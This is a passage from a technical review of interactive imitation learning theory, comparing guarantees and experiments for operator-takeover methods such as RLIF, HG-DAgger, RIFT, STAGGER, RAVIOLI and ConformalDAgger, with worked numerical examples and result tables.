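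V(π*) − V(π̃) ≤ min{V(π*) − V(π_ref), V(π*) − V(π_H)} + δε/(1 − γ).

The minimum is the smaller of the reference policy's shortfall and the operator's. In the last term, ε is the share of steps on which π̃, running alone, acts differently from the operator or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. The factor 1/(1 − γ) again stands in for task length.

Corollary 6.4 covers an operator who judges actions only by their own standard, with no better reference policy available. Luo and colleagues present it as DAgger's bound:

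V(π*) − V(π̃) ≤ V(π*) − V(π_H) + δε/(1 − γ).

If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the last term is 0.1 × 0.2/0.01 = 2. Suppose the best policy scores 90, the reference policy 85 and the operator 82. By the theorem, π̃ falls short of the best policy by at most 5 + 2 = 7, so it scores at least 83. By the corollary, the shortfall is at most 8 + 2 = 10, so the score is at least 80.

The reasoning resembles the proof of DAgger's recoverability theorem, with δ in place of u. A policy with the fewest penalties never chooses an action more than δ worse than the alternative. It loses nothing on steps where the two policies agree, so its total loss is at most δ times the number of steps where they differ.

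Takeover-only training doesn't guarantee that ε is small, because ε covers all the states the learner visits alone, including those the operator never labeled. Without any information about ε, one has to assume it is 1, which raises the last term in the example from 2 to 10. That value equals δT in the takeover-rate bound, with T = 100 steps. The bound is still informative, because most of its strength comes from the assumption that π̃ avoids bad actions altogether.

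A one-state example shows that the loss can reach this limit. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the reference policy picks the better action with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, a learner that picks it with probability 0.7 stays within the tolerance and loses 0.1 on every step, or 10 in total. (The paper's version sets the learner's probability δ above the reference policy's, which would make the learner better. The loss reaches the limit when the probability is δ below.)

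### Conditions behind the theorem

The proof uses a stricter gate than the one defined above. The defined gate compares the learner's action with the operator's, so a bad operator has no reason to object to a learner that copies it exactly. Such a learner has the fewest possible penalties but is no better than the operator, which would contradict the theorem whenever the reference policy is much better. The proof avoids this by having the operator also object when the learner's action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's choice.

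The theorem also assumes that the operator's own driving would pass this stricter test. By the same step-by-step argument, the operator then scores at most δ/(1 − γ) less than the reference policy, which is 10 points in the example. The theorem therefore covers an operator who drives somewhat worse than they judge. It covers a very poor driver with excellent judgement only if δ is large, which makes the guarantee weak.

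Training also has to find π̃. If the learner's expected takeover reward is e below the best possible, the argument still works, with an extra loss of at most

u · e/(2ρ − 1),

where u is the recoverability. This extension is not in the paper, but it takes one line. A bad action lowers the expected takeover reward by 2ρ − 1, so a shortfall of e allows at most e/(2ρ − 1) bad actions, after discounting, and each costs at most u. With u = 2 and e = 1, the extra loss is 2.2 for ρ = 0.95 and 20 for ρ = 0.55. An operator whose takeovers barely distinguish good from bad thus weakens the guarantee even if no training data are lacking.

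Luo and colleagues show that some algorithm can make the shortfall small. The number of samples it needs grows with S/((1 − γ)³e²) times a factor that depends on how well the operator's data cover the states that the best policy visits. Here S is the number of states. At γ = 0.99, the 1/(1 − γ)³ term alone is a million. The result applies to problems with finitely many states and to a more cautious algorithm than RLPD. It gives no practical estimate for a robot that learns from camera images.

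### HG-DAgger's regret bound

When they introduce human-gated methods, Luo and colleagues write that letting the operator take over changes the state distribution but not DAgger's essential idea or regret bound. Spencer and colleagues had concluded the opposite two years earlier, because their Corollary 2 guarantees only that the learner copies recoveries well.

The disagreement comes from using "regret" in two senses. Regret on the takeover labels goes to zero under HG-DAgger at the usual rate for follow-the-leader, so in that sense the bound is unchanged. But Luo and colleagues also use regret to mean the learner's shortfall on the task, which DAgger reduces from quadratic to linear growth in task length. The EIL counterexample proves that this reduction does not carry over, because its learner has zero regret on takeover labels in every round and still needs rescuing on every run.

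Although Corollary 6.4 carries DAgger's name, it does not restore the result for HG-DAgger. The corollary describes π̃, the policy with the fewest takeover penalties, whereas HG-DAgger minimises disagreement with the operator during takeovers. In the counterexample, the learner that always goes left never disagrees with the operator at s1, but it incurs a penalty on every run and so is not π̃. The theorem and the corollary differ in what the operator knows, but use the same training method.

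Luo and colleagues infer from the two bounds that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But the bounds are only upper limits on the shortfall. The method with the smaller upper limit does not necessarily produce the better policy, so comparing the two requires experiments.

### Good and poor operators in simulation

The researchers tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: a robotic hand that turns a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Trained policies of varying ability acted as the operator. Each method started with demonstrations from a good expert, 10 for the walker and 50 for the other tasks, then ran for 100 rounds of five trajectories.

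The table gives results for the best and worst operators. Pen scores are success rates in per cent. For the other tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and some policies exceed it. "Value-based" means the operator follows the gate model, and "random" means takeovers happen at random times.

| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random | "DAgger" |
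|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 | 78 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 | 58 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 | 71 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 | 20 |

With value-based takeovers, RLIF did well even when the operator could barely perform the task. On the walker and the hopper, replacing the best operator with the worst lowered RLIF's score by only a few points. HG-DAgger lost most of its performance, as expected, because it copies the operator.

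The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from comparing value-based and random takeovers. With the worst walker operator, RLIF scored 103 when takeovers followed bad actions and 19 when they came at random. With the best operator, random takeovers hardly lowered the walker score, probably because RLIF penalises the learner's step before a takeover but not the operator's steps during it. The operator's actions therefore look better than the learner's whenever the takeover occurs, which helps if the operator is good.

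One baseline, HG-DAgger with random takeovers, did slightly better than RLIF, scoring 113 on the walker with the best operator, though the difference is within the reported spread. The operator controlled 85 per cent of the steps in that condition, so the learner was mostly cloning long stretches of expert walking.

In these experiments the expert gave labels only where its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold or, in a further condition, at random moments, so the "DAgger" column does not test DAgger as Ross and colleagues defined it in 2011. The results compare RLIF with other ways of using partial labels and do not show how it would do against full labelling by the same expert.

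The initial demonstrations probably contributed to the large differences. Plain cloning scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper. With the worst operators, HG-DAgger scored lower than plain cloning on all three tasks, so the poor operators' labels outweighed the good demonstrations. RLIF had the same demonstrations in its dataset, marked as penalty-free, and did not have to imitate the poor operators' actions.

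The theorem does not explain RLIF's scores, because its bound exceeds any loss that could occur. In practice the simulated operators used a relative tolerance, objecting when the learner's action was worth less than about 97 per cent of their own. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 3 per cent per step permits a total loss of about 3ε times the value at stake. Actions in these tasks are real-valued, so two policies almost never choose exactly the same one and ε is close to 1.

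### Poor judgement

Luo and colleagues repeated the walker experiment with worse reference value functions, trained on data from weaker experts, to see how much the operator's judgement matters.

| Operator's own score | Good reference (110) | Medium reference (60) | Poor reference (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | 86 | 79 |
| 20 | 103 | 67 | 34 |

RLIF scored 103 with an operator who drove poorly but had good judgement, and 79 with one who drove well but had poor judgement. The 79 is unreliable because its reported spread is 50 points. With the weaker driver, though, poor judgement lowered the score from 103 to 34, which is well outside the spread. RLIF relaxes the requirement that the operator be a good driver, but it relies heavily on the operator recognising bad actions.

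Luo and colleagues also ran RLIF on a robot arm with a human operator, who took over by touching a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The human takeovers were evidently informative enough for these tasks, but the success rates do not establish whether the operator followed the gate model, because a different pattern of takeovers could have worked as well.

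### Many ways to avoid a takeover

RLIF's guarantee requires an operator who judges every action in every state by its effect on the task. Pronovost and colleagues studied what happens when the operator objects to much less. They used RLIF to train the lunar lander described earlier, which stayed away from the ground.

In this setting, the operator has only an emergency stop, which ends the run and gives no example of what to do instead. The gate g(s, a) is the probability that the operator stops the run when the policy takes action a in state s. The analysis represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the takeover rate is the sum of these frequencies weighted by g(s, a).

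The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because the takeover rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate form a face of this solid, which may be a corner, an edge or a side. If the face is a corner, avoiding takeovers completely determines the learner's behaviour. If it is a large side, the learner can avoid takeovers in many ways, and the takeovers don't show which of these accomplishes the task.

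The paper's main theorem identifies which of these policies a learning algorithm ends up with. Suppose that some policy never triggers a takeover, and that the learner minimises

takeover rate + w · (divergence from a policy π_q),

where w is a small weight and the divergence measures how differently the learner acts. As w goes to zero, the learner uses only permitted actions, meaning those that some takeover-free policy would use. An action that does not itself trigger a takeover is still ruled out if it leads to a state where one is unavoidable. Among the permitted actions, the learner behaves as if it received a reward of log π_q(a | s) at each step, plus a bonus for acting randomly.

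RLIF's learning algorithm includes such a bonus to encourage exploration, but no preference for any particular policy. This is equivalent to a π_q that chooses all actions equally often, so the reward is the same for every action and contains no information about the task. RLIF then favors states where the operator permits the most actions. A state with ten permitted actions gives a bonus of log 10, or 2.3, per step, while a state with two gives 0.7. A lander whose operator objects only near the ground has more permitted actions higher up, which is consistent with its failure to land.

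Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses a prior policy as π_q. If the learner solves its training problem exactly, RIFT never has a higher takeover rate than the prior policy. RLIF has no such guarantee, because the takeover rate can rise if the bonus for randomness is too large.

The prior has to supply the information that takeovers leave out. To check this, the researchers trained a prior only on takeover penalties. It succeeded in nearly half of its runs, but RIFT did not noticeably improve it.

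These findings are compatible with Luo and colleagues' theorem, because its guarantee weakens as δ grows. In one lunar lander experiment, the operator did judge every action by its value, with tolerances of 1, 3 and 5 points. RLIF worked well when the operator was strict and got worse as the tolerance grew. For γ = 0.99 and ε near 1, the theorem permits a total loss of 100 points at a tolerance of 1 point and 500 at 5 points, while a successful landing scored at least 200. For an operator who watches only for crashes, δ has to be as large as the loss from the worst action they ignore.

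### Gates that depend only on the state

In RLIF, the operator judges the robot's actions, whereas in HG-DAgger the operator takes over when the robot leaves a permitted set of states. Lemma 6 in Pronovost et al. gives a condition under which penalties from a state-based gate like HG-DAgger's also help.

Let Λ be the divergence between the operator's and the learner's choice of actions, averaged over the states that the operator visits. Adding a small penalty for takeovers changes the learner's policy slightly. To a first approximation, each unit of penalty reduces Λ by

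(1/τ) · (average of g(s) over the learner's states − average of g(s) over the operator's states),

where τ is the weight of the bonus for randomness. The penalty therefore brings the learner closer to the operator if the learner spends more time in takeover states than the operator would. For example, it helps if the learner spends 5 per cent of its time too close to the edge of the road and the operator spends 1 per cent there.

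The condition can fail when an operator distrusts the learner in places where the operator would be willing to drive. Suppose the operator takes over at every narrow gap between parked cars and then drives through it. If the learner enters such gaps less often than the operator does, the penalty makes it enter them even less often, and its behaviour moves further from the operator's.

Even when the condition holds, the lemma guarantees less than DAgger's theorem. It describes the effect of one small change and does not show that repeated changes lead to a good policy. Λ is also averaged over the operator's states, like the loss in behavioural cloning, so covariate shift remains.

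### Late and mistaken takeovers

When a takeover comes later than the action that caused it, the gate no longer depends only on the current state and action. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by having the simulated operator react a fixed number of steps after the learner's mistake. The table shows the learner's success rates when it ran without supervision.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
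| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The confidence intervals for RLIF are wide at short delays, about 20 percentage points either way, so the figures for 8 and 16 steps are not clearly different. At 32 steps RLIF failed almost completely. Reinforcement learning can in principle trace a penalty back to an action 32 steps earlier, but the learner has to identify that action among the many it took before the penalty.

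RIFT was unaffected because the prior policy kept it close to reasonable behaviour during learning. In the humanoid experiment by Zhu and colleagues, HG-DAgger lost only about a fifth of its reward under long delays, but the tasks and delays differ too much for a direct comparison. HG-DAgger may be protected in a similar way, because it also starts from demonstrations and keeps imitating them.

Missed takeovers did less damage than delays. When the operator overlooked 90 per cent of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT succeeded in 99 per cent of runs and RLIF in 45 per cent, down from 66 per cent for RLIF with no missed takeovers. On average, overlooking nine bad actions in ten has the same effect as cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.1, which doesn't change how the actions rank.

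Needless stops are more harmful in this setting because each one ends the run and keeps the learner from seeing the rest of it. When a typical successful run had a 90 per cent chance of a needless stop, RIFT's success rate fell to 91 per cent, and at 99 per cent it fell to 61 per cent. RLIF's gate model, with ρ = 0.95, implies a needless takeover every 20 steps on average. If each of those takeovers were an emergency stop, most runs would end long before the task was done. RLIF's operators hand control back, so the learner still sees the later parts of the task.

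Pronovost and colleagues also found that how the algorithm treats the end of a stopped run can matter more than the penalty. EIL and the method by Wagener and colleagues treat a run as over at the first takeover. When Pronovost and colleagues did this with RIFT, the learner avoided takeovers even with the penalty set to zero, because it lost all later reward when a run was stopped. It also no longer followed the prior policy, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore had the algorithm estimate the value of continuing from the state where the operator stopped the run.

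All of these operators were simulated. That made it possible to vary delay and noise separately, but real operators may be late, inattentive and overcautious at the same time, in ways that depend on the task.

### Regret from a fixed rule

When an operator misjudges the same situations in every round, more rounds do not average the errors out as they would random mistakes. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*, prove a simple result about such persistent errors in the training of language models, with no robot or human operator. The model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences in reward between attempts. An "intervention" means going back to an intermediate point in an attempt and generating further continuations from there.

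More continuations are useful only if their results differ, since a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails offers nothing to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the benefit of an intervention by how much it increases the variance of the rewards. They define regret as

the sum over rounds of (benefit of the best available intervention − benefit of the chosen one).

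Proposition C.9 states that if a rule falls short of the best choice by at least a constant c in a fixed share of rounds, its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. The proof adds up the shortfalls. With c = 0.05 in half of 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least 25, and at least 50 if training lasts twice as long. Linear growth is bad here, unlike in DAgger's theorem, because it is growth over training rounds, so the average shortfall never goes away.

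The proposition does not show that any particular rule makes such errors, but one of the paper's experiments suggests that the common rule of intervening where the model is most uncertain is poorly suited to its purpose. Over 1,487 decisions, uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.01 with the actual benefit of intervening, compared with 0.31 for predictions from a controller that learned from the results of earlier interventions. The paper's main theorem shows that the regret of such a controller can grow more slowly than the number of rounds if it explores enough, can represent the benefits accurately, and can keep up with the changing model.

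This regret concerns the choice of where to collect data. It does not measure disagreement with an expert, as DAgger's γ_N does, or the cost of the task. The paper calls it "recoverability regret", but it is unrelated to u, the cost of one wrong action. A human-gated method could have linear recoverability regret and still have no regret on its labels. In the EIL counterexample, every takeover adds another useless label for s1, so a gate scored by how useful its labels are would incur the same loss on every run.

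## Few labels versus selected labels, 2023 to 2025

HG-DAgger collects fewer labels than DAgger and lets the operator decide which states receive them. If the guarantee fails because labels are scarce, a designer can fix it by collecting more takeovers, but no number of takeovers will be enough if the problem is which states the operator chooses. Several theoretical papers make it possible to distinguish these explanations, and they suggest that the operator's choice is the cause. One of them also questions whether imitation needs interaction as often as the quadratic bound implies.

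### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the log loss, which charges a policy log(1/π(a | s)) for each action a that the expert took in state s. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains B policies, including the expert's own. After n demonstrations, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

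8R log(2B/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible reward for a run and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. If each step earns between 0 and 1, R equals T, so the shortfall grows linearly with task length.

A simpler argument for deterministic policies shows how the second factor of T disappears. Let D be the chance that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The policy and the expert produce identical runs until they first disagree, so D is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and covariate shift doesn't affect it. A run without a disagreement loses nothing and any other run loses at most T, so the shortfall is at most T·D.

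A policy with D above x matches all n demonstrations with probability at most (1 − x)^n, which is less than e^(−nx). The chance that any of the B policies does so is at most Be^(−nx), which equals δ when x = log(B/δ)/n. With probability 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the demonstrations therefore has a shortfall of at most T log(B/δ)/n. The older bound, T²ε, is still correct, but it is based on the error rate per step, while the new one is based on how many runs contain an error, which n demonstrations limit directly.

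This reasoning also covers HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations. A learner that fits its whole dataset exactly also fits the demonstrations, so the bound holds wherever the takeover labels came from. Takeovers can't undo the guarantee, but the argument doesn't show that they improve it. The bound did not apply in the earlier example where takeovers pushed the learner towards "always left", because no available policy fitted both kinds of label.

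Foster and colleagues also prove that no imitation algorithm, interactive or not, can improve on a shortfall of order T/n in general, even if a wrong action never reduces the total reward by more than 1. For example, a robot might start each run in one of two states and stay there, with one of the states coming up in only one run out of n on average. There is about a 37 per cent chance that n runs never include that state, whether the expert or the learner is in control. The learner then has to guess the right action there, and a wrong guess loses 1 on every step of the run. Labelling all T steps of each run, as DAgger does, wouldn't help, because the last T − 1 labels repeat the first.

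The result weakens the claim that long tasks always require interaction, but it has conditions:

- The policy class must contain the expert's policy. If the best available policy still has an error rate of ε per step, the bound for cloning with the 0-1 loss is of order T²ε again, and in general no better bound is possible. This fits the suggestion in *To Distill or Decide?* that compounding errors come from policies that cannot represent the expert.
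- The policy must share its parameters across time steps. With a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, log B grows with T and cloning's bound is quadratic. DAgger's bound is then smaller, with the recoverability u in place of R.
- The expert must be deterministic. For an expert who varies, the number of demonstrations can have to grow with T², although interaction does not remove this cost in general.

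Human operators can easily violate the first and third conditions. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the expert was a neural network and the learner had the same architecture. With total reward scaled to stay constant, the shortfall did not grow with task length on a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer sequences requiring a more complicated expert.

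Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to task length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger solves it in a few runs by learning the correction. Cloning cannot learn the correction, so it needs many demonstrations to learn the first action.

### One random label per run

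The number of demonstrations doesn't show how many labels each method uses. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner completes a run alone, and the expert then says what to do in one of the run's T states, chosen at random. STAGGER updates the learner after every label. After N rounds, it picks one of the N learners at random to perform the whole task.

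Under the same assumptions of a deterministic expert and a class that contains the expert's policy, the learner's shortfall is at most

uT · (log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N.

STAGGER leaves 99 per cent of states unlabelled when T = 100, yet it keeps DAgger's linear growth. The proof explains why.

The learner starts with equal weight on each of the B policies and draws a policy according to these weights at each step. When a label arrives, deterministic policies that would have acted differently lose their weight. (In general, each weight is multiplied by the probability the policy gave to the expert's action.) If the policies that agree with the label in round i hold a share w_i of the weight, the learner's log loss is log(1/w_i), and the total weight is multiplied by w_i. The expert's own policy agrees with every label, so the total never falls below 1/B of its starting value. The log losses therefore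 sum to at most log B, however long training lasts.

In the labelled state, the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert is 1 − w_i, which is at most log(1/w_i). Because STAGGER picks this state at random from the learner's own run, the expected disagreement there equals the learner's average disagreement over all its states. These averages sum to at most log B in expectation, and the term 2 log(1/δ) makes the bound hold with high probability. A randomly chosen learner therefore disagrees with the expert on a fraction of about (log B)/N of its own steps, and the recoverability theorem multiplies this fraction by uT.

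The second step requires a randomly selected state. If an operator picked the state, disagreement there could be much higher or lower than the learner's average, so a small total would no longer bound that average.

If T = R = 100, u = 1, log B = 20 and N = 10,000, STAGGER's bound is 1 × 100 × 20/10,000 = 0.2. For cloning, 10,000 labels amount to 100 full demonstrations, so the bound is 100 × 20/100 = 20. Both calculations leave out constants and the confidence terms.

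Spreading the labels over more runs would not by itself close this gap. Suppose the expert gave 10,000 demonstrations and the designer kept one random state from each. The cloned policy would disagree with the expert in about 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent, of the expert's states. STAGGER's learner has the same error rate on its own states. But only the quadratic bound is available for the cloned policy, and it again gives 100² × 0.002 = 20. Labels are equally sparse in both methods, so the hundredfold difference between the bounds comes from whether the labelled states are the expert's or the learner's.

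Answering an isolated question may take more effort than a step of ordinary driving. Li and Zhang write C for the ratio of the first effort to the second. The effort of giving N answers would produce CN labels for cloning, so STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/u. The table continues the example with 10,000 answers for STAGGER.

| C | Demonstrations for the same cost | Cloning | STAGGER, u = 1 | STAGGER, u = 10 |
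|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

The comparison counts labels but not robot time. STAGGER needs 10,000 runs to collect 10,000 labels, and the learner drives alone in all of them, a danger human gating is meant to avoid. The algorithm is also consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In their worst case, the learner gets as much information from one label as from a fully labelled run, so STAGGER reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of runs.

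Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on the two easier tasks, Ant and Hopper.

Li and Zhang present their analysis as a foundation for methods that label only parts of a run, and cite HG-DAgger as a practical example. The theorem supports labelling a small part of each run, but not letting the operator choose which part. They also note that correcting a short stretch may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, and leave the effort such interventions require to future work.

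### Demonstrations before questions

A second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, starts with ordinary demonstrations, like HG-DAgger. It discards every policy that disagrees with any of them, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the bounds for demonstrations alone and STAGGER alone, although the demonstration term may include a larger measure of the policy class.

Li and Zhang also construct a task in which the combination does far better than either source alone. A robot walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step sends it over permanently. Even with the right action, it occasionally slips onto a safe slope, from which the expert steps straight back to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the robot stays until it chooses the one action that gets it out.

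The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning never learns how to leave it. STAGGER's early learners fall off the cliff before they have seen much of the edge, and most of their labels are useless. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations, stays on it long enough to reach the rest area, and queries the expert there. With S states, it needs roughly S/T demonstrations and a handful of labels to match the expert. Cloning can still lose an amount proportional to T after on the order of S demonstrations, and STAGGER can lose as much after on the order of TS labels.

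In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and runs of 100 steps, 800 labels from demonstrations made the later queries much more productive. With only 200 demonstration labels, WARM-STAGGER still had to explore the edge first.

Takeovers would probably work here too. An operator who sees the robot stuck in the rest area would lead it out, which would supply the missing label. The wrong action on the slope would remain unlabelled, but it would cause only a short detour once the learner knew the way out. Selected labels can be very efficient when the operator intervenes where the learner lacks knowledge. The theorem for WARM-STAGGER does not cover this case, because WARM-STAGGER requests labels at random states from the learner's runs.

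### Weighting by the chance of a label

Labels don't have to be equally likely in every state. Let c(s) be the chance that state s receives a label when it appears in a rollout, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If c(s) is known and always positive, dividing by it recovers DAgger's full loss for the round:

average of (o/c(s)) · ℓ(s, π) = average of ℓ(s, π) = ℓ_i(π).

A state with a 5 per cent chance of being labelled enters the data one time in 20, so it gets a weight of 20 when it does. In STAGGER every state has the same chance, 1/T, so the weights are equal and the algorithm can leave them out.

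If a human gate depends only on the state, c(s) is 1 in states where the operator takes over and 0 elsewhere. The takeover labels already have the correct weight, and reweighting can't account for states that look satisfactory to the operator because those states have no labels.

In the earlier example of a 200-step lap, the operator drives 20 steps. The learner disagrees with the operator on one of those steps and on 18 of the other 180. If the operator also labels a random 5 per cent of the 180 steps, or about nine per lap, those labels include 0.9 disagreements on average. Each counts 20 times, giving 18. Adding the one from the takeover gives 19 out of 200, or 0.095, which is the true loss. A single lap gives a poor estimate, with a standard error of about 0.09, but averaging over 100 laps reduces the error to about 0.009. This takes about 2,900 labels, compared with 20,000 for DAgger.

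Random requests for labels bring back one of DAgger's practical problems, because people often label badly when they are not in control. Briefly handing over control at random moments would let the operator steer, but it would also change which states come next.

RLIF's gate model gives every state a positive chance of a takeover. But that chance depends on whether the learner's action is acceptable, so the designer would already have to know where the learner is wrong.

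Even correct weights recover the loss only on the states visited in the rollout, so the distance between the rollout and the learner's own runs needs a separate bound.

### Learners that choose when to ask

A state can safely have no chance of being labeled if the learner already chooses the right action there. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) builds an algorithm, RAVIOLI, on this principle. The learner chooses all the actions in every run and requests a label only when earlier labels leave the right action uncertain.

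With two actions, left and right, the learner estimates f(s), the probability that the expert would answer "right" minus the probability of "left". It also computes Δ(s), the largest difference between this estimate and any function still compatible with earlier labels. If f is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2, the true value lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the expert prefers right and the learner doesn't ask. If f is 0.1 with the same Δ, the expert could prefer either action, so the learner asks.

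With high probability, the true function is among the compatible ones. The learner then chooses the expert's preferred action in every state where it does not ask, so it has zero loss on the unlabelled states. HG-DAgger has no comparable result, because operators also allow actions they would not choose themselves.

The guarantee allows for an expert whose answers are sometimes wrong. It assumes that the expert's most likely answer is more probable than the next one by at least a margin m in every state that a policy following the expert's preferred actions would visit. If the model has F candidate functions for each time step, the learner's total shortfall over all its runs is at most of order T² log F/m², apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall after N runs shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For T = 100, log F = 20 and m = 0.5, T² log F/m² is 800,000, so the guaranteed average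 falls below 1 only after about 800,000 runs.

The limit on the number of questions is similar but includes another factor, the eluder dimension, which measures how many states in a row can still surprise a learner that has the labels for the earlier ones. For linear models it is roughly the number of parameters, but it can be very large for richer classes. Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

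The margin condition suits human experts better than DAgger's assumption of correct labels everywhere. A driver may be sure what to do in normal traffic but unsure in an emergency that a competent policy would never cause, and RAVIOLI's theorem does not require certainty in that emergency.

Sekhari and colleagues also show that the number of demonstrations needed to learn from noisy demonstrations alone can grow as 2^T. An expert who picks the best action 75 per cent of the time gets through 20 steps without a mistake in only 0.3 per cent of runs, so the demonstrations rarely show what lies along the best route. This is compatible with the results of Foster and colleagues because they aim to match the expert's actual performance, including its mistakes, whereas RAVIOLI is meant to match a policy that always takes the expert's preferred action.

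On Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed as well as methods that query at every step, with far fewer queries. For large neural networks, Δ is hard to compute because it requires a search over all functions that fit the labels. HG-DAgger's doubt estimate is a rough substitute that compares only the few networks in its ensemble.

### Calibration from occasional labels

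ConformalDAgger, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, uses the weighting idea to estimate a robot's uncertainty while it works. It places an interval around each action that the learner proposes and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. After each label it adjusts the width q by

(k/c) · (miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the operator's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The target miss rate α is 10 per cent, k is a step size, and c is again the chance of a label. Without a label, q stays the same.

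With k = 0.01 and c = 20 per cent, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. These changes balance when one labelled action in ten is a miss. Dividing by c keeps the average adjustment the same as if every step had a label. Zhao and colleagues conclude in Proposition 1 that the miss rate over all steps, labelled or not, approaches α in the long run, regardless of how the states and expert actions arise.

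The guarantee does not limit how poorly the robot performs the task, because a robot that always steers badly can still have a miss rate of 10 per cent if its intervals are wide enough.

The weighting also requires that, given what the robot has observed, the chance of a label not depend on whether the operator's action falls outside the interval. Human gating violates this condition because operators take over when they want a different action from the learner's. An operator who intervenes mainly at the worst moments would produce intervals that suit those moments but are too wide for the rest of the run.

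Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by modelling the operator's own interventions as random. In the main simulations, the chance of an intervention was a constant 20 per cent. In the test with a real robot arm wiping a whiteboard, the interface prompted the operator at random to produce the same rate. The results therefore show how the method works when randomly timed human labels are added to those the robot requests.

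ConformalDAgger was most useful when the operator's goal changed. After a simulated operator switched goals, the share of steps with an intervention rose from about 20 to 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for EnsembleDAgger, which requests labels partly based on disagreement among several networks. The additional labels helped the learner adapt sooner. When the goal stayed the same, the methods performed about equally well.

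### Real-valued actions

Cloning's linear bound, STAGGER and RAVIOLI all rely on a learner that can match the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is unrealistic for commands such as steering angles. From n exact samples of a smooth function, a learner can predict its values to within about 1/n and still have an expected 0-1 loss of 1, because it almost never gets a value exactly right. The chance D of at least one disagreement per run is then also 1, which makes cloning's linear bound useless.

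Measuring the distance between actions does not rescue cloning in general. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both without any control and under the expert's control. They prove that on some of these systems, a learner trained only on demonstrations that returns a smooth, deterministic policy has an error of at least order

1.05^T × (the best achievable error on the expert's states),

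until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. If the system can be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^T, and no choice of policy or training method based on demonstrations alone avoids it.

A simplified version has a single number x as its state. At each step x becomes either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, where a is the action, and the learner doesn't know which sign applies. The expert does know and cancels the first term exactly, so x is 0 from then on and the demonstrations never reveal the sign. Suppose the learner uses a = kx. An error then grows by a factor of |1.1 + k| or |k − 1.1| per step, and whatever k is, at least one of these is 1.1 or more. At that rate, an error of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 after 50 steps. (The theorem's own example uses more dimensions so that the system is also stable without control.)

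One expert label at any x other than 0 would reveal the sign. The lower bounds cover only learners that have no further contact with the expert or the system, so they do not apply to DAgger or human-gated training. In this example, takeovers would work as well as full labelling, because an operator who steps in once the drift is visible supplies the missing label.

Stability also gives interactive training a substitute for recoverability. By a lemma in the same paper, if disturbances die out under the expert's control and the expert's policy is smooth, an action error adds at most L times its size to the remaining cost, for some constant L. The chain of hybrid runs behind DAgger's recoverability theorem then gives

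extra cost ≤ L · T · (average distance between the two policies' actions on the learner's own states).

With L = 5, T = 200 and an average distance of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 1. The paper does not state this bound, but it follows from combining the two results. The corresponding argument for cloning holds only if disturbances die out under the learner's control, which demonstrations cannot ensure when the system is unknown.

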